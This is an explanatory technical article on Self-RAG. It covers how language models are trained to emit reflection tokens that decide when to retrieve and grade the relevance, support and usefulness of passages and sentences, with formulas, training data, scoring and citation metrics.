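# Self-RAG and Reflection Tokens: Language Models That Grade Their Own Retrieved Evidence

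## What are reflection tokens, and what problem were they meant to solve?

Self-RAG is a method for training a language model to look things up while it answers and to grade, in its output, both the evidence it fetched and the sentences it wrote. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and IBM, introduced it in *SELF-RAG*. The name builds on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model receives passages from a document collection to use in its answer. Self-RAG adds a small set of reflection tokens, special vocabulary items that the model writes among the ordinary words of an answer to record a decision or a grade.

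One of the paper's training examples shows all four types of reflection token. The question is "when did walking dead season 7 come out". The output opens with a retrieval token set to *yes*, which triggers a search. A Wikipedia passage about the television series follows, and it includes the premiere date, so a reader can check the answer against it. A relevance token then marks the passage as *relevant*, meaning that it is useful for this question. The answer is "October 23, 2016". A support token marks the date as *fully supported* by the passage, and a usefulness token rates the answer 5 out of 5.

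### Retrieval-augmented generation and its faults

A language model without retrieval can draw only on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Parameters store common facts fairly well and rare ones badly. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3, a leading model of the time, correctly answered 19% of the test's 4,000 questions about the least-known subjects.

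RAG supplies the missing facts when the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name. Its system split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turned the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and picked the passages whose vectors best matched the question's. A generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, received the question joined to a retrieved passage and wrote the answer. Swapping in a newer document collection updates such a system without retraining it. Many later systems are simpler and paste the top few passages into the prompt of an existing model.

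Asai and colleagues objected that this recipe fetches a fixed number of passages for every request, whether or not they help. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top retrieved passage for each question, 17% of the answers went from wrong to right, but 10% went from right to wrong. The passage contained the correct answer for only 14% of the questions whose answers went from right to wrong, compared with 42% overall. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* that irrelevant information in school arithmetic problems also sharply lowered accuracy.

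Newer models still have this problem. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test in which documents without the answer cut a model's factual scores by 30–40% compared with no documents. Training on question-answer examples with irrelevant context reduced the loss to 10%. In a small experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model was about six points more accurate with no passages than with the retrieved ones. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer all 147 times. Much of that comes from the prompt, which told the model to answer only from the context, so the result reflects strict instructions as much as distraction.

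One remedy is to retrieve only when needed. Mallen and colleagues retrieved a passage only if the Wikipedia page for the question's subject had fewer views than a set threshold. This worked better than always or never retrieving, but it relies on each question having one identifiable subject. Self-RAG's retrieval token replaces this rule with a decision the model learns to make.

Commercial chatbots now routinely decide whether to search the web, but they differ widely in how often they do. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. On the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat searched, doing so raised its factuality rating from 2.81 to 3.50 on a scale up to 5. For Claude, the rating fell from 3.41 to 3.29, which suggests that many of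 its searches were unnecessary.

The other fault is that the answer may go beyond the passages or contradict them. Putting a passage in the prompt makes some continuations more likely, but it doesn't force the generator to stick to the passage, and Asai and colleagues point out that ordinary RAG models weren't explicitly trained to do so. Citations can hide the problem. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the output of four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to.

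This fault persists. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited the AI-written overviews above Google's search results, using about 3,600 health questions they submitted in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. The two audits aren't directly comparable because the 2023 figure counts uncited sentences as failures, while the 2026 figure excludes them and comes from a classifier, corrected for its known errors. Agnoli and colleagues also found no relation between an overview's accuracy, judged against physicians' criteria, and how well its sources supported it, so an accurate overview may still lack support from the pages it cites.

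### Tokens, special tokens and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "cryptocurrency" may split into "crypt", "ocur" and "rency" (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*). A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use, typically 32,000 to 128,000. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a decoding procedure picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

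Some entries in a model's list of tokens mark structure instead of representing language. Most models have one that marks the end of a text, and chat models have others that mark where a user's turn begins. Adding a special token means adding an entry to the list, along with the numbers that represent it inside the network. The new entry has no meaning until the model is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. If the examples consistently place a *fully supported* token after sentences that a passage backs, the model learns to put it there too.

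The model predicts a reflection token the same way it predicts any other token. The same network assigns probabilities to "October" and to *relevant* and *irrelevant*, and software can read the probabilities of the reflection tokens as scores. The generator therefore grades its own sentences, and nothing outside it checks those grades while Self-RAG is answering.

### The four types of token

Asai and colleagues define each of the four types of reflection token by its input and possible values. The retrieval token records a decision about retrieval, and the other three are grades, which the paper calls critique tokens.

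| Token | Input | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (Retrieve) | The question and any answer text so far | Whether to fetch passages now | Yes, no, continue with the passage already in use |
| Relevance (ISREL) | The question and one passage | Whether the passage gives useful information for the question | Relevant, irrelevant |
| Support (ISSUP) | The question, one passage and the text just written | How far the passage backs that text | Fully supported, partially supported, no support |
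| Usefulness (ISUSE) | The question and the answer | How helpful the answer is | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The retrieval, relevance and support tokens apply to each segment, which in Self-RAG is one sentence, while the usefulness token appears once, at the end. When the retrieval token is *no*, there is no passage to grade, so the relevance and support tokens do not appear. A training example that asks for a poem about a sunset has *no* before every line and a single usefulness grade after the last.

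A passage can share a question's topic and still be irrelevant if it doesn't help answer the question. The paper's labelling instructions include an example that pairs a question about the minimum age for the US House of Representatives with a passage on the qualifications for the Senate. The correct label is *irrelevant*, because the passage doesn't help answer a question about the House.

Self-RAG uses the lowest support value both when the retrieved passage contradicts a sentence and when it doesn't address the sentence's claim. In one sample output, the model wrote that a British banker had been chief executive of the firm Coutts since 2010, but according to the retrieved passage, he stepped down in 2015. The model then graded its own sentence as contradictory. A later section discusses exactly what *fully supported* means, which is harder to define.

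Usefulness measures whether a response looks like a helpful and informative answer, regardless of whether it is true or supported by evidence. A fluent, detailed falsehood could therefore score a 5. Asai and colleagues took the measure from the "perceived utility" that Liu and colleagues measured. In one example, the question is who is prime minister of the UK as of 2023, and the reply that Boris Johnson held the post from 2019 to 2022 scores a 2 because it is correct but doesn't answer the question.

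### Where the idea came from

Reflection tokens combine two older techniques, control tokens and reward models. Control tokens are labels that steer the text a model writes next, for instance towards a certain style. Reward models are separate networks that score a model's outputs, so that reinforcement learning can train the model to score higher. Reflection tokens are entries in the model's vocabulary, like control tokens, but Self-RAG uses them mainly to grade text that already exists, as a reward model does. A separate critic model adds them to the training data beforehand, and the generator learns to predict them along with the words. Asai and colleagues present this as needing much less compute than reinforcement learning, which they did not use. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), which includes Self-RAG as a strong baseline, mistakenly describes Self-RAG's training as partly reinforcement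 learning.

Models that show their sources also predate Self-RAG. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) learned from human feedback to answer questions using a web browser, and a 2022 DeepMind system learned to support its answers with verified quotes. Self-RAG's three-level support scale follows WebGPT's. Gao, Yen and colleagues noted in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) that these early systems relied mostly on commercial search engines and closed models, which made their results hard for outsiders to evaluate. Self-RAG came with public code and trained models, so other researchers could test it.

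### Entailment models and the tests

Much of that testing uses an entailment model, also called an NLI (natural language inference) model. This classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or neither. For example, "The seventh season premiered on October 23, 2016" entails "Season 7 came out in 2016", contradicts "Season 7 came out in 2018", and is neutral towards "Season 7 was popular". This task is close to that of the support token, but entailment models have separate categories for contradictory and neutral, and usually have none for partial support.

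Several of the tests in later sections need only a short answer. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA by turning entries in the Wikidata database into about 14,000 questions on subjects from famous to obscure. Asai and colleagues used 1,399 of them, all about subjects with under 100 Wikipedia page views a month. TriviaQA is a larger set of general factual questions, and the Self-RAG tests used 11,313 of them. For both, an output counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer. PubHealth consists of claims about public health to label true or false, and ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science exam questions. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The original paper didn't use it, but it is common in later work.

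Two tests require longer answers. ASQA contains ambiguous questions, and the answer should cover every reading. For example, "When did the US break away from England?" could refer to the declaration of independence in 1776 or the peace treaty of 1783. In the other test, the model writes a biography of a named person. A metric called FactScore splits the biography into small factual claims and calculates the share that a reference source, usually Wikipedia, supports.

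The Self-RAG paper also uses ASQA to score the model's citations, following the rules of ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues introduced. ALCE uses TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. φ(P, s) is 1 if TRUE classifies text P as entailing statement s, and 0 if not. C is the text formed by joining the passages that s cites.

- Citation recall for a statement is 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1, and otherwise 0. The score for an answer is the average over its statements.
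- Citation precision works citation by citation. A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 while φ(C without c, s) = 1, so that c fails alone and the rest manage without it. Its precision is 1 if the statement's recall is 1 and c is not irrelevant, and otherwise 0. The score is the average over all citations.

Suppose a sentence cites three passages that together entail it. The first passage is irrelevant because it doesn't entail the sentence alone, and the other two entail the sentence without it. If the other two are both relevant by the same test, recall is 1 and precision is two thirds.

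Under these rules, if the cited passages support only half of a sentence, the sentence's recall is 0 and so is the precision of every citation in it. A support token could instead record *partially supported*. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their precision measure overlooks citations that support part of a statement. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes an example from ASQA in which one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only one of its claims. ALCE counts the second citation as redundant, though a careful writer might well include it.

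A system can also easily get high citation scores by copying. Gao and colleagues found that returning the top retrieved passage as the answer and citing it scores almost perfectly on both measures. ALCE therefore also reports fluency and correctness. Copying the full passage lowers fluency because it doesn't read like a human answer, and copying only its first two sentences lowers correctness because they leave out too much of what the question needs.

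## How is a model trained to write reflection tokens?

Asai and colleagues first trained the critic, a separate model that labels the generator's training data. The critic learned by imitating GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and then added reflection tokens to a large set of existing requests and answers. They trained the generator on this labeled data. For the retriever, they used an existing model called Contriever without further training.

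### GPT-4 labels a sample

Having people or GPT-4 provide every label would have been expensive, and relying on GPT-4 would also have made the results harder to reproduce. Asai and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 label only a random sample of their data and trained the critic to reproduce those labels. After discarding replies in the wrong format, they had 12,594 labels for retrieval, 19,317 for relevance, 11,181 for support and 3,831 for usefulness.

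Each type of token had its own instructions, followed by one or more worked examples and the case to label. Retrieval had two prompts. In the first, GPT-4 saw only the user's request and judged whether finding documents would help produce a better response. In the examples, "What is the capital of France?" was labeled *yes* because a search can still help with a widely known fact. Finding the area of a circle with radius 4 was labeled *no* because a document is unlikely to contain that exact answer. These labels depend on the kind of request, not on whether the generator could already answer it. The page-view rule of Mallen and colleagues, by contrast, is meant to pick out questions that a model would probably get wrong.

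The second retrieval prompt is for deciding whether to retrieve partway through an answer. It gives GPT-4 the request, any earlier sentences, a passage already retrieved and the next sentence. GPT-4 labels the sentence *continue* if the passage alone can verify it, *no* if it needs no factual check, as with an opinion, and *yes* if checking it takes more information. GPT-4 can read the sentence before deciding whether it needs evidence, whereas the generator has to decide before writing it.

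### The critic learns to imitate GPT-4

The critic began as Llama 2 7B, an openly available language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Asai and colleagues added the reflection tokens to its vocabulary and fine-tuned it on GPT-4's labels with this objective:

max_C E[ log p_C(r | x, y) ], with ((x, y), r) drawn from D_critic

- C is the critic, and max_C means that training adjusts its parameters to make the expression that follows as large as possible.
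- x is the request, y is the answer text, and r is the reflection token that GPT-4 chose.
- D_critic is the set of examples that GPT-4 labelled, and E is the average over them.
- p_C(r | x, y) is the probability that the critic assigns to r after reading x and y.

The formula is a shorthand, since the critic also reads a passage when it grades relevance or support.

The logarithm is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls steeply as the probability nears 0. If GPT-4 chose *fully supported* and the critic gives that token a probability of 0.9, the example contributes −0.11 to the average. At a probability of 0.1, it contributes −2.30. Training therefore changes the critic most on examples where it gives GPT-4's choice a low probability. It raises the probability of GPT-4's label even when that label is wrong. On examples kept out of training, the critic matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieval labels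 and 73.5% of usefulness labels. A later section compares both models with human judgment.

### Where the answers came from

The critic's main task was to label 145,619 pairs from eleven datasets. Each pair contained a request and a reference answer, which the dataset supplied.

| Dataset | Contents | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Alpaca | General instructions | 26,168 |
| Stanford Alpaca | General instructions | 25,153 |
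| FLAN-V2 | Older language tasks rewritten as instructions | 17,817 |
| ShareGPT | Chatbot conversations that users shared | 13,406 |
| Open Assistant 1 | General instructions | 9,464 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Conversations that draw on Wikipedia | 17,367 |
| Natural Questions | Questions typed into a search engine | 15,535 |
| FEVER | Claims to check against Wikipedia | 9,966 |
| OpenBookQA | Multiple-choice science questions | 4,699 |
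| ASQA | Ambiguous questions with long answers | 3,897 |
| ARC-Easy | Multiple-choice science questions | 2,147 |

The first five datasets make up 63% of the pairs and cover many kinds of requests, including many that need no evidence. They come from a collection that Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) assembled in *How Far Can Camels Go?* to compare ways of training models to follow instructions. According to the paper, people wrote the Open Assistant answers, OpenAI's models generated both Alpaca sets, and various models produced the ShareGPT answers. The two Alpaca sets and ShareGPT supply 44% of all the pairs, so language models wrote a large share of the reference answers.

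The other six datasets mostly consist of tasks that require factual knowledge. Some resemble the tests that Asai and colleagues ran afterwards. ASQA supplied both training pairs and test questions, and ARC-Easy is the easier companion to ARC-Challenge, one of the tests. The generator had therefore already been trained on those kinds of questions.

### Turning a reference answer into a training example

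For each pair, Asai and colleagues ran the following procedure:

1. The critic decides whether retrieval would help with the request. If not, the example gets no passages, and the critic grades only the answer's usefulness.
2. If retrieval would help, the retriever searches for passages, using the request and the entire reference answer as its query.
3. A standard program splits the reference answer into sentences.
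4. For each sentence, the critic decides again whether retrieval is necessary, given the request, the earlier sentences and the passage found at first. If the decision is *no*, the sentence goes in without a passage.
5. If the decision is *yes*, the critic grades each candidate passage for relevance, and grades how well each relevant passage supports the sentence.
6. One passage goes into the example, in front of the sentence. A passage qualifies if it is relevant and supports the sentence fully or partially. If several qualify, the one that the retriever scored highest goes in. If none do, the procedure picks a passage at random.
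7. After the last sentence, the critic adds a usefulness token for the whole answer.

Step 6 does not prioritise full support over partial support. If the retriever's highest-scoring passage supports half of a sentence and a lower-scoring one supports all of it, the procedure inserts the first and labels it *partially supported*. The random pick gives the generator examples of *irrelevant* and *no support*. If the procedure dropped every sentence without a good passage, the generator would be trained only on favourable grades.

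Step 2 gives the retriever more information than it has after training. In the example about *The Walking Dead*, the query would contain the date "October 23, 2016" as well as the question, which makes it easier to find a passage that states the date. When Self-RAG answers a new question, the retriever has only the question and whatever the generator has written so far. The training data differs from the process of answering on this point, although Asai and colleagues describe it as precisely mimicking that process. The training passages probably fit the answers better than the passages the generator receives later.

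One pair from GPT-4 Alpaca goes through most of the branches. The request is "Give an example of a situation where you have to delegate tasks", and the reference answer describes a manager organising an event. In the first sentence, the manager realises how much there is to do. The critic labelled this sentence *no*, so no retrieved passage precedes it.

The second sentence lists the tasks, such as drawing up a guest list and booking a venue, and here the critic output *yes*. The inserted passage is an encyclopedia entry that defines delegation as assigning responsibility to someone else, normally from a manager to a subordinate. The critic graded the passage *relevant* and the sentence *partially supported*. The second grade seems too high, since the entry doesn't mention an event, guest list or venue.

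The critic chose *no* for two more sentences, then *yes* for one in which the team's graphic designer takes on the invitations. The passage inserted before that sentence describes who should attend a software design workshop, and the critic graded it *irrelevant*. The rule allows an irrelevant passage only when no candidate qualifies, so this one was picked at random. No support token follows, because the critic grades support only for relevant passages. The sentence about the designer is unchanged. From examples like this, the generator learns to write *irrelevant* and then continue with an answer that doesn't use the passage.

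### The generator learns words and tokens together

The generator also began as Llama 2, in separate versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Its objective is:

max_M E[ log p_M(y, r | x) ], with (x, y, r) drawn from D_gen

M is the generator, x is the request, y is the reference answer, r now stands for all the reflection tokens that the critic added to the answer, and D_gen is the set of labelled examples. As before, E is the average over the examples. The answer y is now to the left of the bar, because the generator has to learn to write the answer as well as the grades, whereas in the critic's objective it was to the right, as part of the input.

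Because the generator predicts one token at a time, the logarithm becomes a sum with one term for each token. In practice, training minimises a loss, which is this sum with its sign reversed. Wang and colleagues write out such a loss for ordinary instructions, with a mask that leaves some tokens out of the sum. Adapted to Self-RAG, it is:

L = −Σⱼ mⱼ log p_M(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here tⱼ is the token in position j. The mask mⱼ is 1 if that token belongs to the answer or is a reflection token, and 0 if it belongs to the request or to a retrieved passage. The reflection token *fully supported* therefore counts as much as any answer token.

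A masked passage's tokens are still among t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁ when the generator predicts the next sentence, so the passage can influence the answer and its grades. The mask only stops training from rewarding the generator for predicting the passage. In the *Walking Dead* example, the passage has dozens of words, while the answer is a date with four reflection tokens. Without the mask, most of the loss would measure how well the generator reproduces Wikipedia text, which the retriever supplies anyway.

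The code that Asai and colleagues published includes a demonstration of the trained generator. When prompted for the difference between llamas and alpacas, the generator output "Sure!", then a retrieval token and two markers for a passage, and stopped. It had learned to request a passage and did not generate one itself.

Later systems that learn to search by reinforcement learning use the same mask, for much the same reason. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) warns that training on retrieved text teaches a model to generate external content when it should be learning when and how to search. *R1-Searcher* (2025) masks the retrieved documents because the model is not meant to write them. *ZeroSearch* (2025), in which a second language model stands in for the search engine, measured the effect on a model with 3 billion parameters. The average score on seven question-answering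 tests was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without. This modest gain is only indirect evidence for Self-RAG, which uses a different kind of training.

Training required little computing power by the standards of 2023. Asai and colleagues report using four Nvidia A100 processors with 80 GB of memory each. But according to their published code, they used eight 40 GB processors for the smaller generator and four 80 GB ones for the larger, and the smaller would fit on one or two. They trained on the data three times in batches of 128 examples, or about 3,400 updates. To save memory, they limited examples to 2,048 tokens for the smaller generator and 1,524 for the larger.

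### Why labelling in advance costs less

Asai and colleagues could have used reinforcement learning to train the generator towards good grades. In the usual method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model keeps writing new answers during training, so the reward model that scores them has to run throughout. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) counts at least four models in use at once: the model in training, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting model that keeps training from drifting too far, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect.

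Self-RAG runs the critic before the generator's training starts, so only the generator has to be in memory from then on. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts memory use at 18 bytes per parameter for ordinary fine-tuning and 40 for PPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is about 126 GB for fine-tuning and 280 GB for PPO, excluding the computation's intermediate results.

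PPO also takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives rough operation counts for a model with P parameters and a batch of T tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning takes about 6PT operations to process the batch and update the model. A PPO step takes about 16PT, or 2.7 times as many, not counting the operations needed to generate the answers and run a reward model on them.

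Labelling in advance also takes computation, since the critic has to grade several passages for each sentence that needs evidence. But the critic does this only once, and the same labelled data can train generators of different sizes. Asai and colleagues also call their approach more stable than PPO. They did not train a PPO version of Self-RAG for comparison, so we can only estimate how much computation their approach saves from general figures like these.

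The gap in memory has narrowed since 2023. A newer method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), needs no value model because it compares several answers to the same question. The survey puts its memory use at 20 bytes per parameter, only 11% more than fine-tuning, although generating the extra answers takes time. That figure applies only if there is no reward model in memory either. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead checked whether the final answer exactly matched the correct one, partly to save the resources a trained reward model would need. This check takes little computation, but it cannot grade a passage or determine whether a particular sentence is supported.

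### The grades belong to other writers' sentences

In PPO, a reward model scores text that the model in training has just written. In Self-RAG, GPT-4 and the critic finish labelling before the generator's training begins, so neither labels a sentence that the generator wrote. Every support token in the training data follows a sentence from a reference answer, which a person or another language model wrote. GPT-4 labelled a sample from the same datasets, so the critic also learned from reference answers. Once Self-RAG is in use, however, the generator grades only its own sentences. A later section covers how this difference affects the accuracy of the grades.

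The sentences in the training data were also written before the retriever looked for passages to go with them, whereas in use the generator receives a passage first and then writes a sentence that should draw on it. The story of the manager was already complete when the retriever found the encyclopedia entry on delegation, so the entry played no part in it.

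## How do the tokens steer an answer as it is written?

A trained generator writes words and reflection tokens in turn, and a small program fetches a passage whenever the retrieval token is *yes*. Asai and colleagues also have the program use the tokens' probabilities to decide when to search. The program has the generator write several candidates for each sentence and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The generator's parameters stay fixed, so a user can change how the system behaves without retraining it.

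Each sentence of an answer goes through these steps:

1. The generator reads the request and the answer so far, and computes the probabilities of the retrieval tokens.
2. If the program decides not to search, the generator writes the next sentence as an ordinary language model would and grades only its usefulness.
3. If the program decides to search, the retriever uses the request and the previous sentence as its query and returns several passages, five by default.
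4. The generator handles each passage separately. It writes a relevance token, a candidate for the next sentence, and then the support and usefulness tokens.
5. The program scores the candidates and keeps the best two.

The process then starts again from each of the two, and at the end the program returns the best sequence of sentences.

The model writes the relevance token before the candidate sentence, so the token can affect the wording. It writes the support token after the sentence, so a poor support grade can only lead the program to pick another candidate. Self-RAG never rewrites a sentence, so if all five candidates are poor, the least bad one normally goes into the answer.

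The model writes each candidate sentence from one passage, which the system can then cite. This makes citation simple, but the support token grades the sentence against that passage alone. If a sentence combines facts from two passages, neither fully supports it, even when the two together do. ALCE's citation recall, by contrast, checks each sentence against all the passages it cites, joined together.

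### When to search

The program searches if

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities of those two retrieval tokens and δ is a threshold that the user sets. Asai and colleagues set it to 0.2 for most of their tests, which strongly favours searching. Suppose the generator gives *no* a probability of 0.75 and *yes* 0.25. Left to pick the likelier token, it would write *no*, but 0.25 is above the threshold and the program searches anyway. It skips the search only when *no* is at least four times as likely as *yes*.

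For ASQA, Asai and colleagues set the threshold to 0, so the program searched before every sentence. ASQA's scoring includes citations, and a sentence written without a passage has nothing to cite. The command in their published code does the same with a setting that always retrieves. The ASQA results therefore don't test whether the generator can predict when a search is needed.

A higher threshold means fewer searches and less computation. When Asai and colleagues varied the threshold on PubHealth and PopQA, the number of searches changed greatly on both. As searches became rarer, accuracy fell less on PubHealth than on PopQA. This fits the earlier findings about rare facts, since the PopQA questions all concern obscure subjects.

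The formula leaves out *continue*, the retrieval token for reusing the current passage. In a sample biography of the footballer Ronaldinho, the generator triggered retrieval of a passage for the first sentence and wrote *continue* before each of the next two. Only the first sentence has a support token. The paper's outline of the algorithm gives steps for *yes* and *no* but not *continue*, so it doesn't specify how the program should score sentences that follow *continue*.

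In principle, the retriever can run a new search for every sentence, with a query that changes as the answer grows. The tests made only limited use of this. For short answers, the system typically retrieved once. For ASQA, every system used the same five passages per question, supplied with ALCE, so that the comparison would be fair. The tokens therefore helped choose among those passages but did not affect which passages were in the set. The published script for long answers also uses passages fetched beforehand.

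### Keeping two candidates

Self-RAG chooses sentences with a beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and drops the weaker ones at each step. Many text generators apply beam search to single tokens, but Self-RAG applies it to whole sentences. Within a sentence, the generator picks the most likely token each time.

With five passages and a beam width of 2, the program generates five candidates for the first sentence and keeps two. It then generates five possible second sentences for each and keeps two of the ten resulting partial answers. The published code stops after six segments by default, but its commands for ASQA and the biographies raise the limit to seven.

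Keeping a second candidate helps because an opening sentence can score highest for closely following its passage, yet leave the generator with little to say next. If the runner-up leads to a much better second sentence, the program can still return that version. The paper gives a formula for scoring one sentence but none for combining the scores of successive sentences, so its description of the search is incomplete.

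PubHealth and ARC-Challenge need a different final step, because they allow only a few answers. The program adds up the scores of all candidates that give the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total, so several lower-scoring candidates can together beat the highest-scoring one. For example, if one passage leads to "false" with a score of 2.6 and four others lead to "true" with 1.2 each, the totals are 2.6 and 4.8, and the program answers "true".

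### The segment score

The score of a candidate sentence is the probability of its text plus a weighted sum of its three grades:

f(y, d) = p(y | x, d, earlier text) + w_rel · s_rel + w_sup · s_sup + w_use · s_use

- y is the candidate sentence, d is the passage behind it, and x is the request.
- p(y | x, d, earlier text) is the probability that the generator assigns to the sentence's words.
- s_rel, s_sup and s_use are the scores for relevance, support and usefulness.
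- w_rel, w_sup and w_use are their weights, which are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5 by default.

The three scores come from the probabilities of the critique tokens:

s_rel = p(relevant) / (p(relevant) + p(irrelevant))

s_sup = (p(fully) + 0.5 · p(partially)) / (p(fully) + p(partially) + p(no support))

s_use = (−1 · p(1) − 0.5 · p(2) + 0 · p(3) + 0.5 · p(4) + 1 · p(5)) / (p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + p(4) + p(5))

Each denominator rescales the probabilities of one token type so that they add up to 1. They may otherwise add up to less, because the generator spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, including ordinary words. If *relevant* has a probability of 0.60 and *irrelevant* 0.20, the relevance score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

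Relevance and support scores run from 0 to 1, while usefulness runs from −1 to 1. Its default weight of 0.5 offsets the wider range, so each of the three grades can move the total by at most 1. A usefulness grade of 3 adds nothing, and a grade of 1 or 2 lowers the score.

Because partial support gets half credit, very different judgments can receive the same score. The support score is 0.5 whether the generator assigns all its probability to *partially supported* or splits it equally between *fully supported* and *no support*. A reader might treat these cases differently, because in the second case the sentence may have no backing. The half credit and the usefulness weights appear in the paper's appendix. The main text has a simpler formula that counts only the most desirable token of each type, which would give the first case a score of 0.

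The program needs a usefulness score for every candidate, but the training examples contain a usefulness token only after the last sentence. Asai and colleagues don't say how well the generator can score usefulness partway through an answer.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the sentence gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a sentence of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12 and one of 40 tokens has 0.015. With the plain product, the text probability would be close to zero for most sentences, and the grades would decide almost every choice between them. A common remedy is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which would be 0.9 in both cases and could matter as much as a grade. The paper's formula does not correct for length, and the instructions for the published code mention only a switch that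 includes the text probability, so it is unclear whether the code makes this correction.

LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to documents, omits the term from its simplified version of Asai and colleagues' method. The program first has the generator answer without any passage. If that answer contains a request for retrieval, the program discards it, fetches passages and has the generator answer once from each. It scores each new answer by adding relevance, support and half of usefulness, then returns the one with the highest total. This version has no retrieval threshold or beam search, so it suits only short answers.

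### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The question is when season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out, and the program has to choose between two candidate sentences. Candidate A comes from a passage about season 7 and gives the full premiere date. Candidate B comes from a passage about the whole series. It reads more smoothly and names the month and year, but its passage mentions only the month.

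For candidate A, the generator assigns probabilities of 0.80 to *fully supported*, 0.15 to *partially supported* and 0.05 to *no support*, so the support score is 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.875. For candidate B, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, so the score is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.55.

The usefulness scores are 0.75 for A and 0.90 for B. A score of 0.75 could come from probabilities of 0.6 for a grade of 5, 0.3 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 3, since 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. With the default weights, the totals are:

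| Term | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Text probability | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Relevance × 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Support × 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.55 |
| Usefulness × 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| **Total** | **2.50** | **2.40** |
| Total without support | 1.625 | 1.85 |

Candidate A wins by 0.10. Without the support term, B would win by 0.225, because its text is more probable and the generator rates it as more useful. The two candidates tie when 1.625 + 0.875w = 1.85 + 0.55w, where w is the support weight, which gives a w of about 0.69. The program picks A, the better-supported sentence, only when the weight is above that.

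The example also shows how much the result depends on the generator's grades. If the generator had overrated B's passage and given B a support score of 0.70, B would have won with 2.55. A later section covers the errors that come from picking the best-graded candidate.

### Soft weights and hard filters

The weighted sum is a soft constraint because a poor grade lowers a candidate's score, but high scores elsewhere can make up for it. Asai and colleagues also describe a hard constraint, in which the program discards any candidate with an undesirable token, such as *no support*.

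A hard filter depends only on which token the generator writes, not on how close the decision was. Suppose the probabilities of full, partial and no support are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40 for one candidate, and 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45 for another. If the generator writes the most likely token each time, the first candidate gets *no support* and is removed, while the second gets *partially supported* and stays. But the first has the higher soft score for support, 0.475 compared with 0.30, because that score is calculated from the probabilities.

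Only a filter can rule a sentence out, because the soft score ranks candidates against each other and some candidate always comes first. The sample biography of the British banker still contained the sentence about his job at Coutts, even though the generator had graded it as contradicting the passage. A filter on that grade would have removed it, so someone building a medical or legal system might prefer the filter. They would also have to decide what the system does when no candidate passes the filter, such as searching again or declining to answer, which the paper doesn't specify.

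### What a higher support weight does

Asai and colleagues varied the support weight on ASQA, using the smaller generator. Raising the weight increased citation precision but reduced fluency, as measured by MAUVE, which compares the statistical patterns of generated and human-written text. They explain the trade-off by noting that longer, more fluent text often contains more claims that the citations don't fully support. Liu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in AI search engines.

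Copying probably contributes too, since Gao and colleagues found that it lowers fluency. Repeating the passage is the safest way to get a high support score, so a higher weight on that score favours copied sentences. In their demonstration about llamas and alpacas, Asai and colleagues supplied a short passage about alpacas. The generator wrote *relevant*, repeated a sentence from the passage word for word, and graded it *fully supported* and 5 out of 5 for usefulness. The answer is correct, but a long answer written this way would read like a set of excerpts.

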